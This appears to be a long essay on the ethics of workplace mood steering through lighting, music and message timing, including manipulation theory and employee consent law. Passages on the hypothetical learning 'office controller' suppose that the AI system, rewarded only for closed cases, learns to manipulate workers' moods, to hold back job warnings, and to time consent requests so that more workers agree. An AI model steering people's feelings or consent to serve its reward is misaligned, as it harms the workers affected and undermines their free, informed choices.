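Critics of the Facebook study had two main complaints, according to the "Emotional Contagion" section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*. Users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms of service, and no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics. The paper treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of the researchers were based, decided that its rules on human research did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

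In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US federal rules on research with people. But Verma was concerned that its practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

Kramer responded that the effect on users was the smallest that could be detected statistically, and that the team never meant to upset anyone. In a statement quoted at length in *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment*, Kramer also admitted that the benefits of the research may not have justified the anxiety it caused. HIIG's *All the world's a laboratory* recounts the psychologist Tal Yarkoni's argument that talk of manipulation is overblown for an effect this small, and that online platforms make similar changes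 all the time without users' knowledge.

The small effect is a good answer to the charge that Facebook made people miserable, but a weaker answer to the complaint about consent, because nobody knew how large the effect would be until the experiment was over. If platforms routinely do the same thing, that could equally be a reason to worry about the practice.

### Altered voices and faces in calls

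In the early voice experiments, people heard changes to their own speech. Newer software can change what each person in a conversation hears or sees of the other. Science News' *Smiles tweaked by AI can boost attraction, a speed-dating study shows* describes an experiment in which 31 people had four-minute video chats while software slightly strengthened or weakened their smiles. People reported the most attraction when the software strengthened both partners' smiles. They did not notice the changes to their faces.

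A company could do the same with a manager's voice or face in a call with staff. *Emotion-Aware Prefix* (2026) describes a method for giving converted speech a chosen emotion. The method raised the accuracy with which the audio conveys that emotion from 47.5% to 91.2%, while preserving the speaker's identity. These figures don't measure what a listener would feel.

A commercial product already changes voices in the other direction, from customers to staff. SoftBank (2026) launched SoftVoice for call centres in February 2026, before a Japanese requirement that companies protect staff from abusive customers, which was due to start that October. The software makes a harsh voice calmer without changing the words (Asia News Network, *Japan's SoftBank launches AI service for call centres*, 2026).

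A worker who knows that SoftVoice is running knows its purpose but still can't hear how the customer really sounds. Telling staff about the software once, when they start using it, would not let them hear what it changes in each call. A light on the screen could show when the software is active, and a button could let the worker hear the original voice.

### Whether disclosure destroys the effect

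Disclosure probably matters most when an influence works by misleading people about where a feeling comes from. Besides reporting their own experiment, Goupil and colleagues cite a classic study by Schachter and Singer (1962), who gave people injections of adrenaline. Participants who knew what the drug would do could attribute a pounding heart to the injection, and they showed weaker emotional reactions than those who did not know. Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results.

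Another well-known finding, that a forced smile makes people happier, failed to replicate across many laboratories. Goupil and colleagues suspect that awareness explains this failure too, as participants may often have worked out why they were holding a pencil in their mouths.

Most of the ways the office controller can affect mood don't depend on a mistake of this kind. The students who worked with their own playlists knew when the music was on, and their mood still improved. The hospital doctors could see that a message was about mood, and such messages still helped after a bad week. The retina also responds to light regardless of what the person believes.

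Research on nudges also supports the view that disclosing an influence often does little to weaken it. A nudge is a change in how someone presents a choice, such as making one option the default. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked people to fill in hypothetical instructions for their end-of-life medical care, with one option already selected. The default still influenced people's choices even when the researchers told them about it.

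An open-label placebo is an inactive treatment that a doctor tells the patient is inactive. In *Placebos without Deception*, Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues (2010) studied 80 patients with irritable bowel syndrome. They gave pills labelled as placebos to some patients and no pills to the rest. After three weeks, 59% of those taking the pills reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of the others.

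Neither result applies directly to an office. Someone who dislikes a default can choose another option, but a worker can't simply choose not to feel livelier when the music starts. The patients wanted relief, and the researchers told them that placebos could produce it. A worker who learns that the music is meant to get more cases closed has a less appealing explanation, and may resent it. The patients also knew whether they were taking pills, which may have affected how they rated their symptoms.

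Telling workers about a setting could also make it more effective by raising their expectations, as may have happened in the English trial of blue-white office light. An employer who announced such lamps as a benefit might get a better result than one who installed them quietly, although workers would then be responding partly to the announcement.

Openness doesn't make an influence harmless, either. *Exploring a Real-time Feedback Display of Non-Verbal Cues in Online Work Meetings* (2026) describes a sidebar that shows people how many minutes have passed since they last smiled or nodded. Six of the 18 participants said its neutral wording let them respond in their own time. But one user, despite knowing how the display was affecting them, smiled or nodded more often to keep the number down, "even if it didn't feel natural".

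None of the office trials of light, sound or message timing randomly assigned which workers were told the purpose, so how disclosure changes their effects on mood remains uncertain. Suppose a setting improves mood by 0.14 standard deviations and disclosure halves the benefit. By the usual sample-size formula, a company would need about 25,600 daily observations to detect the loss, or 128 working days of data from all 200 workers. It would also have to keep half of them uninformed throughout, so the test would itself involve covertly influencing workers' moods.

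A company can tell workers which settings may change, how they may affect mood and what the controller maximises, without waiting for that test or announcing every adjustment. Workers in the Japanese drowsiness trial received a partial notice of this kind. If a setting still works after such a notice, the employer can't claim that secrecy was needed to make it work. If it stops working because workers now understand why they feel as they do, the employer was relying on their misunderstanding, which is relevant to whether the influence was manipulative.

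## When shaping a worker's mood is manipulation

When people call an influence manipulative, they usually mean that it wrongs someone by how it works on them. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) lists everyday examples, including putting someone in an emotional state that makes an option seem more appropriate than it is. A manager who waits until the end of the office party to ask for weekend work may be doing this.

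Most philosophers treat what manipulation is and when it is wrong as separate questions. For example, an interrogator may be right to manipulate a terrorist's feelings to find a hidden bomb. An office setting could likewise be manipulative but justified, or wrong for a reason other than manipulation, such as ruining people's sleep.

### Four accounts, applied to mood

One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers only influences that produce behaviour without deliberation, as people imagine, probably wrongly, that subliminal advertising does. Hardly any mood-shaping would qualify, because a worker under a bright lamp still decides whether to open the next case. Guilt trips and peer pressure would not qualify either, though most people call them manipulative.

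A broad definition of manipulation covers any non-rational influence on a decision. Playing brisk music to workers would count, because it gives them no reason to close more cases. But so would showing smokers graphic pictures of diseased lungs, or dressing up for a job interview. The philosopher Jason Hanna suggests a narrower definition, in which the manipulator intentionally uses non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Music that makes people rush their decisions would still count, but a lamp that helps a drowsy worker think clearly would not.

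Robert Noggle's 1996 account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. In his view, beliefs should be true, attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice at hand, and emotions should fit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these norms, as Iago does when he gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but rejects it.

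Noggle's norm for emotions is hard to apply to moods. Anger at a customer is appropriate if the customer was rude, but a mood need not be about anything, so it is less clear what would make a flat or cheerful mood appropriate. The account works better for a mood's effects on particular judgements. If cheerfulness makes a worker underestimate how tiring an extra shift will be, the worker has a false belief, and someone who caused the cheerfulness for that purpose has used trickery.

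Philosophers also disagree about whose standard determines whether a state is faulty. On Noggle's original version, manipulators try to induce a state that they themselves regard as faulty. A manager who sincerely thinks staff overreact to bad news could then soothe them without manipulating them, even if their alarm was justified. On an objective version, the manager's sincerity would not matter.

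Other philosophers focus on whether the influence is hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decision-making covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. Many effects of light on mood are covert in this sense, even when everyone can see the lamp.

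Alan Strudler describes a narrower case, in which the influence works only because the person doesn't know how it works. The happier voice in the headphones may be an example, since it seemed to lose its effect on speakers who noticed something wrong. Office lighting probably isn't, since its effect doesn't depend on keeping people unaware.

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In one of Klenk's examples, Zaire, an online marketing expert about to turn 30, keeps seeing advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why they appear, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, whether an influence counted as manipulation would depend on the target. Suppose two people work under the same secretly programmed lamps, and one of them happens to find the lamp schedule on a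 shared drive. The company has treated them identically, but only the one who didn't find the schedule would count as manipulated.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator M acts manipulatively towards a person S if and only if both of these are true:

- M aims for S to do, think or feel something by means of some method.
- M disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons S may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

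The manipulator may be right that S has such reasons, but is still careless because they would have chosen the same method even if it had not shown S those reasons. Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* later renamed this carelessness "indifference", because the older word made manipulators sound lazy, when many plan with great care.

This account fits the office controller closely, because the controller's reward doesn't depend on whether a setting shows workers a reason for anything. But it also covers much harmless behaviour, such as a parent distracting a toddler from a tantrum. Klenk accepts this and suspects that careless influence is often permissible. So even if the controller manipulates people, that doesn't settle whether the company should switch it off.

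### Workplaces that shape what people want to feel

These accounts mostly examine one influence at a time, on a person whose wishes are already settled. Slaby (2016) argues in *Mind Invasion* that workplaces also shape what people wish for. In Slaby's example, an intern arrives at a large company not knowing when to joke, when to look enthusiastic or which fears to hide. A few years later, the same person is showing a new intern around and realises how natural it has all become.

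Philosophers writing about how surroundings affect feelings had mostly studied people who choose their own aids, such as someone who carries mementoes and lucky charms for comfort. Slaby calls this the user/resource model and thinks it fits offices badly. A company's emotional style exists before an employee arrives, and managers often shape it to serve the company's goals. In *Immersion at Work*, Mühlhoff and Slaby (2018) describe affect between people at work as "a subtle device for governing individuals".

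Slaby calls this shaping of mood "mind invasion" when it goes noticeably against people's earlier inclinations and harms them in the long run. The main example is work email, which makes people feel connected and important but also anxious about missing something, so they keep checking it at night. This can happen even if no single message is manipulative.

The same could be true of the office controller. Each day's music might have a trivial effect, but after a year a new recruit could come to think that work normally feels like a hurried, slightly tense afternoon. Slaby argues from examples and other scholars' studies of office life, and offers no measurement of how often such changes occur or how long they last.

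Slaby also concedes that there may be no such thing as an uninvaded mind, since everybody absorbs feelings and habits from the surrounding culture. Slaby suggests telling good shaping from bad by asking whether the people concerned would endorse it on reflection, and whether they have enough say in how their workplace develops. But Slaby acknowledges that the workplace has already shaped the people whose endorsement this test relies on.

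### Who decides what a feeling means

*Implementing Affective Sovereignty*, a newer proposal, defines affective sovereignty as the right of individuals to remain "the ultimate interpreters of their own emotions". If software labels a worker as angry and the worker disagrees, the worker's view prevails. This rule can be applied without first defining manipulation.

Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, tries to derive this authority from the limits of measurement. Inoshita treats the meaning of an emotional expression as the distribution of labels that people would give it under fixed instructions. Suppose half of all annotators would call a message "confused" and half "disappointed". The chance that two randomly chosen annotators disagree is then

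1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5

With only five annotators, the same formula applied to their votes gives 0.4 on average, so the message looks less ambiguous than it is. Adding annotators removes that error but not the underlying disagreement, which stays at 0.5. A classifier that outputs "confused" with high confidence doesn't resolve the ambiguity either.

Inoshita then adds the explicitly moral premise that nobody should treat a system's output as authoritative about something the system cannot determine even in principle. Someone still has to interpret the feeling. The person having it knows the most about its context and could be harmed if a wrong label changes how they see themselves, so Inoshita concludes that they should have the final say.

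Disagreement among annotators is a weaker reason to defer to a worker's own reading of a message than it seems. It shows that strangers can't settle what the message means, but the worker's reading could also be uncertain. The main reasons to defer to the worker are that the worker knows the context and that doing so helps avoid harm, and these are good reasons whether or not annotators disagree.

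Affective sovereignty has a bigger gap when it comes to mood steering, because a company could let workers correct every label and still change their moods. The office controller doesn't need labels, so it never overrides anyone's account of how they feel. To cover this case, affective sovereignty would have to include a right to know what is acting on one's feelings. There is a good argument for adding that right, because a worker who blames coffee for restlessness caused by the lamps can't interpret the feeling correctly.

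So far, the evidence that software can respect this authority comes from simulation. According to *Who Gets to Say How You Feel*, adding the framework's constraints reduced an "interpretive override score" from 32.4% to 14.1%. A test with 48 people was planned but had not taken place.

### The argument that every room affects mood

An employer might reply to all of this that offices have always influenced feelings. The argument goes like this:

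1. Every office has some lighting, some level of sound and some time at which messages arrive.
2. All of these can affect mood, so an employer can't avoid affecting it.
3. Nobody does wrong merely by doing something unavoidable.
4. If some setting has to be in place, choosing a good one is no worse than leaving it to chance.
5. Choosing settings for their effect on mood therefore wrongs nobody.

Defenders of nudges make a similar argument about a cafeteria manager, who has to put some food at eye level and might as well choose the healthy food.

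The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an example. Jones is on the way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that some bumping is inevitable. One of the other passengers is a rival for the job, and Jones deliberately bumps the rival out of the door just before it closes. Jones could have avoided that bump.

The office argument has a similar flaw. An employer can't avoid affecting workers' moods, but it can easily avoid working out that a particular worker is tired and brightening that person's lamp. It could run the same lighting schedule for everybody or give each worker a dimmer switch. Messages are an even clearer case, because the obvious default is to deliver them when they are sent.

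The subway story is partly unfair to employers because Jones harms the rival. If Jones had instead steered a tired passenger towards an empty seat, the passenger might still object to a stranger's hand on their back, but few people would be outraged. Responding to an individual can also be kinder than treating everyone alike, as the trial of wellness messages for hospital doctors suggested.

But those doctors had installed the app and rated their own moods in it. The result supports helping people who have reported how they feel, not inferring their feelings from a camera or their typing speed to get more work out of them.

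The argument does justify choosing ordinary shared settings that are good for the people in the room. An office manager who picks pleasant lamps hasn't wronged anyone, even without mentioning mood. But the argument fails when the employer uses a particular person's emotional state to pursue something that person might not want.

### The argument that feelings are evidence

The most serious objection to mood steering is that it can deprive workers of information. Boredom may show that a task is pointless, anger that someone has been unfair, and fatigue that the body needs rest. The argument has five steps:

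1. Workers' feelings often tell them something true about their situation.
2. Workers rely on those feelings when they decide whether to rest, complain or leave.
3. Muting a feeling without changing its cause takes away the evidence and leaves the problem in place.
4. It is wrong to take away someone's evidence about a decision in order to profit from the result.
5. An employer that mutes workers' boredom, anger or fatigue for its own gain therefore wrongs them.

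This is close to Noggle's idea that an emotion should be appropriate to the situation, but it only requires the muted feeling to be useful, even if it isn't a perfect fit.

An employer could answer that feelings are poor evidence. Someone may be furious with a manager because a customer was rude an hour earlier, or exhausted because a neighbour's dog barked all night. Moods also bias judgement, so a calmer worker may see an unfair decision more clearly than an angry worker would. Feeling better is also good in itself, and a dentist shouldn't withhold anaesthetic just because pain is informative.

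A worked example shows how useful poor evidence can be. Suppose a manager treats a worker unfairly on 10% of days. The worker feels angry on 70% of those days and on 20% of the others. Most of the anger is then misplaced, because only 28% of angry days involve unfair treatment:

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.28

Unfair treatment is still almost three times as likely on a day when the worker feels angry as on an average day, which is reason enough to look into what happened. If soothing sound halves the chance of anger on both fair and unfair days, the remaining anger is just as informative, but the worker feels it on only 35% of unfair days, half as many as before. Calm also becomes less reassuring, because the chance that a calm day was an unfair one rises from 4% to about 7%.

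The effects of light, sound and message timing can add up across an office even if, as the employer might argue, they are too small to matter for a single person. Suppose each of the 200 support workers takes an unscheduled break whenever tiredness passes a certain level, which happens on 30% of afternoons. If tiredness follows a bell curve, lowering its average by 0.14 standard deviations would cut that share to about 25%. The workers would take nine or ten fewer breaks a day in total, and none of them would notice anything unusual.

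The point about relief is stronger. A runner who takes a painkiller gets relief and still knows the ankle is injured. If a coach secretly put the painkiller in the runner's water, the relief would be the same, but the runner might keep training on the ankle. Employers can usually provide relief openly, by telling workers what the setting does and letting them keep track of their hours. If the company really thinks feelings are unreliable guides, it can also give workers a better guide, such as a record of how long they have gone without a break.

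The argument is against relief that hides a problem from the person who has it while somebody else profits from the problem continuing. It therefore doesn't rule out making tired or angry people feel better.

### Six cases

The accounts give different answers in particular settings. In all of these cases except the announced light, the employer has told workers nothing.

| Case | Trickery | Hidden influence | Careless influence |
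|---|---|---|---|
| The lamps brighten at 2 pm, and a notice explains why | No, since alertness suits the job | No | No, if the employer cares whether workers understand |
| The same light, with no notice | No | Yes, if it exploits a weakness in how people decide | Yes |
| Soothing sound before news of a pay cut | Yes, if people become calmer than the news warrants | Yes | Yes |
| An overtime request held until the worker is cheerful | Unclear, since the cheerfulness is genuine | Yes | Yes |
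| Calming an emergency dispatcher during a call | No, since composure suits the job | Doubtful, since it exploits no weakness | Yes |
| Masking fatigue so that people work on | Yes, since people feel less tired than they are | Yes | Yes |

The table leaves out bypassing reason as a criterion because it doesn't separate the six cases. Under the literal version, none of them is manipulation because people still deliberate, and under the loose version all of them are because each involves a non-rational influence. Under Hanna's narrower version, calming the dispatcher would not be manipulation, since the dispatcher probably thinks better when calm, but masking fatigue would be.

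The two lighting cases differ only in the notice. Workers get the same light and become equally alert, so the cases are equivalent on the trickery account. That seems to miss something, because a worker who has read the notice can move desks or discount a sudden urge to take on more work. But it also seems harsh to accuse a company of manipulation for installing a timer and forgetting to mention it. The hidden-influence account handles this better than it first appears to, since an alert worker isn't obviously worse at making decisions, and light that exploits no weakness wouldn't meet that account's definition of manipulation.

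On Klenk's account, the company's reasons for posting the notice matter too. If it wanted workers to understand why the extra alertness might be useful to them, it wasn't careless. But if its lawyers insisted on the notice and the managers would have been just as happy without it, the announced light could also count as manipulative. That result is odd, and workers couldn't check which reason the company had.

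People agree most about the pay cut case. A worker who hears bad news while unusually calm may ask fewer questions and accept a worse deal. The remaining dispute is about the manager who sincerely thinks everyone will panic over a small reduction. On Noggle's original account, that manager isn't trying to induce a faulty state. This seems too generous to managers, who have a strong incentive to believe a pay cut is no cause for alarm.

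In the overtime case, the software waits until the worker is in a good mood instead of changing their mood. The worker may have a good reason to be cheerful, such as a daughter's exam results, so the emotion can be appropriate. Noggle's later Mistake Account (2025), which also covers choices people make against their own better judgement, would count this as manipulation if cheerfulness led the worker to agree to a shift they thought they should refuse. The hidden-influence account explains the problem more directly, because the worker doesn't know that the employer picked the moment or why.

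This case also separates attempted manipulation from successful manipulation, because software that misreads moods would often send the request at a bad moment. Susser and colleagues hold that an attempt counts as manipulation only if it influences the person without their awareness. Klenk's conditions describe what the manipulator is trying to do, so the employer would be acting manipulatively even when the software misread the worker's mood.

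Calming the dispatcher is the best case for mood steering. The caller needs help quickly, the dispatcher wants to give it, and panic would get in the way. Klenk would presumably still call it manipulation, but permissible. Shlomo Cohen, who defines manipulation broadly enough to include putting an insecure person at ease, argues that manipulation isn't typically bad. Others think there is always some moral reason to avoid manipulation, though stronger reasons can outweigh it. On that view, an honest method is better whenever it would work equally well. An honest method probably would work as well here, because the service could explain the system during training, without interrupting calls.

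Masking fatigue is the clearest case of manipulation. It gives workers a false impression of how much more they can do, and they harm themselves by acting on it. A notice would make a difference because workers who knew about the lamps could allow for being more tired than they feel, as people do when they drink coffee to finish a shift.

### When nobody meant to do it

In each of these cases, a person decided what to do. The office controller could arrive at most of the same practices by itself because they raised the number of closed cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar algorithm that tries different versions of a website and keeps whatever increases some behaviour. The algorithm could end up with a design that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen it.

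Philosophers have suggested several ways to describe this. The algorithm manipulates people if manipulation can be unintentional, but not if it requires intention. Some take a middle position, saying that software manipulates in a looser sense or exerts a "manipulation-like" influence. The fault may also lie with the designers, who didn't take enough care to prevent manipulative methods.

Marcia Baron's work supports this last approach. Baron argues that a person can manipulate others by aiming to get them to do something while being reckless about the means. A company that rewards the controller for closed cases aims to get more cases closed. Whether the company is also reckless depends on what it could have foreseen and what it did about that.

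An employer whose learning system controls light, sound and messages can less plausibly say it didn't know the system could affect workers' moods than one that bought a lighting timer in 2010. Published research shows how such systems can learn to reach their goals by influencing people's feelings, and how designers can discourage this. A company that never checks for it is choosing not to know, and its workers will care more about that choice than about whether the software had intentions.

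### Tests of legitimacy

An employer doesn't have to settle the definition of manipulation before acting. Anne Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics it is often more useful to identify which feature of an influence prompts the accusation and ask whether that feature is a problem. Four such features recur in the accounts and cases, and an employer can draw a test from each.

One test is who benefits. Employers will often say that everybody does, since a cheerful office may also be a productive one. A more revealing test is what the company would do if a setting helped only the workers or only the company. Would it keep a setting that improved workers' moods but added nothing to output? Would it drop one that helped close three more cases a day but sent people home exhausted? A company that would do neither is using workers' feelings as a tool, even if they happen to enjoy the results.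 But benefiting workers isn't enough to justify steering their moods, since few philosophers think that manipulating someone for their own good is always fine.

Another test is whether workers would endorse the influence if they knew how it worked and what it was for. Settings that rely on a misunderstanding fail this test, while calming the dispatcher passes if the dispatcher would endorse it. Asking workers is better than guessing their answers, because employers tend to imagine staff who agree with them. Slaby's problem remains, since people may endorse whatever they have got used to, and a soothed worker may be too contented to object. The company could reduce this problem by asking new recruits before they start and everyone else after two weeks with the system switched off.

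The next test is whether the influence affects a decision in which the worker's interests conflict with the employer's, such as whether to rest, refuse overtime, ask for a rise, report a manager, join a union or resign. Soothing music is therefore more troubling before news of a pay cut than during a difficult customer call. The test needs some limits, because a mood can affect every decision a person makes that day. A workable rule would be to keep music and other mood levers at their ordinary settings whenever the employer announces changes to pay or conditions or asks for extra work. Fatigue needs a separate rule, since workers may have to decide whether to rest at any time.

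The last test is whether workers can refuse the influence. A worker can switch off a desk lamp's automatic mode but can't avoid a ceiling speaker without leaving the room. Workers also have to know about an influence before they can refuse it, and they must be able to refuse without being put at a disadvantage. Whether that last condition is met depends on what counts as valid consent between an employer and an employee.

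These tests can conflict, and they shouldn't all carry the same weight. If a setting affects a worker's decision that could go against the employer's interest, a general benefit to workers can't make up for secrecy, because the evidence they lose may be what they need to protect themselves. If a setting has little bearing on such decisions, like slightly warmer light in the morning, a general notice and an easy way to complain may be enough.

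The office controller holds critical comments until four o'clock, which gives workers a better morning and the company more closed cases. Many workers might endorse the delay, and an option to receive everything immediately would let the rest refuse it. But if a comment warns that the worker's job is at risk, the delay takes away most of a day that they could have spent disputing the criticism, calling a union representative or applying for other jobs. The controller's reward counts only closed cases, so it gives the controller no incentive to treat that warning differently from a remark about spelling.

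## What consent requires at work

A company could try to avoid the charge of manipulation by asking its 200 support workers to agree to the office controller. Agreement can weaken such a complaint. A customer who buys a calming wristband and switches it on can hardly complain of being calmed, but someone who thinks the wristband measures blood pressure might. Whether a worker's agreement weakens the complaint depends on how the company obtained it.

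The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, recognises consent only if it is "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) explain each condition and add that people must be able to change their minds. *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues, 2023) starts from a similar list that Planned Parenthood wrote for sexual consent. That list also requires enthusiasm, which some of the study's participants thought too much to ask of people who simply want to use a product.

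The GDPR's conditions for consent concern personal data. A worker could validly agree to let the company record how fast they close cases without agreeing to lamps that change how alert they feel, so the company needs their agreement to both.

### Information and understanding

According to the European Data Protection Board, people need to know at least who is responsible, what data the organisation will collect, what the data is for and that they can withdraw. For the office controller, they also need to know what it can adjust and that it is rewarded for the number of cases closed. Companies will be tempted to soften their description of the reward. "We adjust the lighting for your comfort" is false if the controller is rewarded only for closed cases, even if people are more comfortable as a result.

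Effects are harder to disclose, because nobody knows which settings the controller will favour or how people will feel in the evening. The company can admit this and report what trials of similar changes have found. Chowdhary and colleagues' participants wanted this kind of evidence, and one suggested something like a nutrition label.

A company can also check whether people have understood. The European Data Protection Board gives the example of a firm that asks a representative panel of customers what its consent request means, and keeps testing until they understand it. An employer could ask a panel of workers, "If a setting closed more cases but left you exhausted at night, would the system stop using it?" The controller would keep using the setting, so anyone who answers yes has misunderstood how it works.

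To consent, workers need to know what the system is for and what it might do to them, but not why the learned policy picks a particular setting. Even the engineers may not know that. Patients similarly agree to anaesthetics knowing their purpose and possible effects without understanding the chemistry.

### Separate choices and a way out

Consent to one purpose doesn't cover another. In another of the Board's examples, a cable network with permission to use viewing habits to recommend films has to ask again before using them for targeted advertising. At work, someone might accept brighter light but refuse music, or let the controller use records of their pace to time messages but not let a manager use those records to judge them.

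Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) reports that twenty-six Meta employees allege the company turned data from keystrokes, screens, messages and email into productivity scores and used them to choose whom to lay off. A federal judge declined to halt the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case. In the same article, Benjamin Granger of Qualtrics, which sells employee-survey software, distinguishes monitoring, which is often secret and punitive, from "listening", which employers tell workers about and whose results they report only in aggregate. The distinction is sensible, but an employer that keeps individual records can switch from listening to monitoring without collecting any new data.

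Withdrawing consent has to be as easy as giving it. The Board rejects the practice of a music festival that takes consent with a click but accepts withdrawals only by telephone during office hours. A worker who consents with one click should be able to withdraw with one click at any time. The company must then stop using the data, and must delete them unless it has another legal basis for keeping them.

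Workers must also be able to refuse or leave without being disadvantaged, which is hard to arrange. In the earlier example, brisk music added three cases a day, so over twenty working days someone who refuses it would close 60 fewer cases than a colleague who accepts it. If managers rank staff by cases closed, those who refuse fall behind even though nobody means to punish them. To prevent this, the company would have to compare them only with their own past results or with other people working under ordinary settings.

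### Why freedom is doubtful

The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, concluded in its 2017 opinion on data processing at work that employees are "almost never in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent". They depend on the employer for their living, so they may be afraid to refuse even if nobody threatens them. The opinion allows an exception only when neither accepting nor refusing has any consequences. It adds that leaving a default setting unchanged isn't consent.

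The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, likewise describes consent as "not usually appropriate" in employment in *Data protection and monitoring workers* (2023). The European Data Protection Board gives an example of the rare exception. A film crew is coming to an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there whether they mind appearing in the background. Anyone who minds gets an equivalent desk elsewhere until filming ends.

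Consent is much harder to rely on for the office controller than for the filming, which ends and doesn't require the employer to have any particular person appear. The controller runs every day, and each worker's agreement to the music may let the company handle three more cases a day, so workers can guess that a refusal will be unwelcome.

Chowdhary and colleagues heard about this pressure in six focus groups with 15 people, including managers, developers and union organisers. They asked participants to imagine an optional wellbeing app that their managers encouraged them to use. Several described consent at work as tacit or expected. When the researchers suggested that workers could raise concerns with their manager, one participant said this would mean "outing yourself as someone with concerns". Another didn't want to have to tell a manager about being autistic. One participant partly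 disagreed, saying an offer to the whole staff would be fine as long as nobody singled out individuals. Many participants worked in technology or research, and support workers who are easier to replace may feel more pressure than they did.

People validly consent to many unwelcome conditions of a job, such as night shifts, uniforms and customers who shout. If depending on a salary made it impossible to consent to a mood-regulating lamp, it would seem to make it impossible to consent to the employment contract too.

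Regulators avoid this conclusion by separating what the job requires from what the employer merely wants. A company needs some personal data to pay its staff, so it relies on the contract and doesn't ask for consent. It can't extend this basis to other data just by adding clauses. In one of the ICO's examples, an employer's contracts state that it uses video surveillance to improve productivity, but the clause isn't enough because less intrusive methods exist. The guidance also contrasts a test pilot, whose heart rate needs watching for safety, with an office worker, who wouldn't expect such monitoring.

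This settles the legal question better than the moral one. Someone who has other job offers and knows about the controller before accepting the job seems to have agreed to it much as they would to a night shift. But an applicant can ask other people what night shifts are like, and the contract gives the hours, whereas the controller's effects are hard to notice and may be different next year. The comparison is fairest for recruits who learn about narrow, fixed settings before they sign, and weakest for existing staff who are given a new system and a form without warning.

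Some changes to an office are acceptable without everyone's valid consent, such as repainting the walls. The Article 29 Working Party expects most employers to rely on other legal grounds, such as a legitimate business interest pursued by necessary, proportionate and minimally intrusive means. Even valid consent can't override an outright legal ban. An employer with a legal ground other than consent still has good reason to let people refuse, because some will know that a setting is bad for them before any measurement shows it.

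### One speaker and ten people

Suppose ten people share a room with a ceiling speaker, and each would agree to the music with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all ten agree is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

In about 65% of such rooms, at least one person refuses, so the company must either turn the music off for everyone or impose it on someone who said no. In an open-plan office of 200, the chance that everyone agrees is less than one in a billion.

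Colleagues' answers aren't really independent. People who work together may have similar tastes, which makes agreement more likely, but they may also copy each other or give in to pressure. Requiring everyone to agree adds to that pressure. If each of the ten independently had a 10% chance of refusing, the chance of exactly one refusal would be 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 39%, making a single refuser the most likely outcome. That person would be depriving nine colleagues of their music, and those colleagues would probably find out who it was. A majority vote would remove this pressure by removing each person's power to refuse.

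Sharing with fewer people helps. Two people who share a lamp would both agree 81% of the time.

### Agreeing to something that keeps changing

After a few months of learning, the controller follows a policy that did not exist when people signed the form. The European Data Protection Board holds that consent lapses if the use of the data changes considerably, but a learning system may change that use a great deal through a series of small steps. If the controller made the afternoon light 2% brighter each week, the light would be twice as bright after 35 weeks, though no single week's change would seem to require a new form. The company therefore has to measure change from what people agreed to rather than from last week's setting.

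Workers could agree to limits instead of particular settings, such as a maximum brightness and a maximum delay for messages. The controller could then learn freely within those limits, and the company would have to ask again before widening them. The agreement also has to cover what information the controller responds to and what it maximises, because a lamp that brightens whenever a worker slows down is a way of hurrying that worker, even if it stays within its permitted range.

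### Agreeing in an altered mood

The office controller decides when non-urgent messages arrive, including requests to renew consent. Unless someone exempts these requests, the controller could deliver them when people are most likely to say yes. It would even have an incentive to influence the answers, in the sense Everitt and colleagues define, because more consent means more desks to adjust and so more cases closed. Renewals are too rare for it to learn quickly from one office how to do this, but a request could still arrive during pleasant music by chance.

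Suppose 80% of workers would renew in their ordinary mood, and the music raises willingness by 0.14 standard deviations, which is how much messages lifted hospital doctors' moods after a bad week. If willingness follows a bell curve, about 84% would now renew, or seven more people out of 200. Nobody could identify those seven, and all of them would sincerely say they had chosen freely.

The Board considers consent invalid when inappropriate influence prevents people from exercising their free will. Whether a slightly better mood does this is debatable, since people often sign things in good moods. But here the employer asking for the signature also runs the system that affects the worker's mood. If the employer can easily keep the request separate from that system, it has no good excuse for not doing so.

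### What people asked for in Eindhoven

Wu and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology interviewed eight groups of research staff and student designers, 26 people in all, about mood-aware workspaces. After a real meeting, each person sketched how the group's mood had risen and fallen, and the group then discussed the sketches and the technology.

Some participants had already experienced an automated office. Its curtains and lights adjusted themselves, often to the wrong level and sometimes in the middle of a meeting, and colleagues with different preferences argued because the group had no control over either. These participants suggested dividing the lighting into zones or letting people customise it. One participant wanted the curtains to show why they were opening or closing.

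Participants could also see benefits, such as music that suited the mood or adjustments that revived a tired group. But they wanted the system to act as an assistant whose help they could decline, and one said that it "shouldn't force interactions or mood changes". Most were uneasy about sharing personal data such as heart rate and preferred the room to show only a general level of mood. Some worried about what a supervisor might see.

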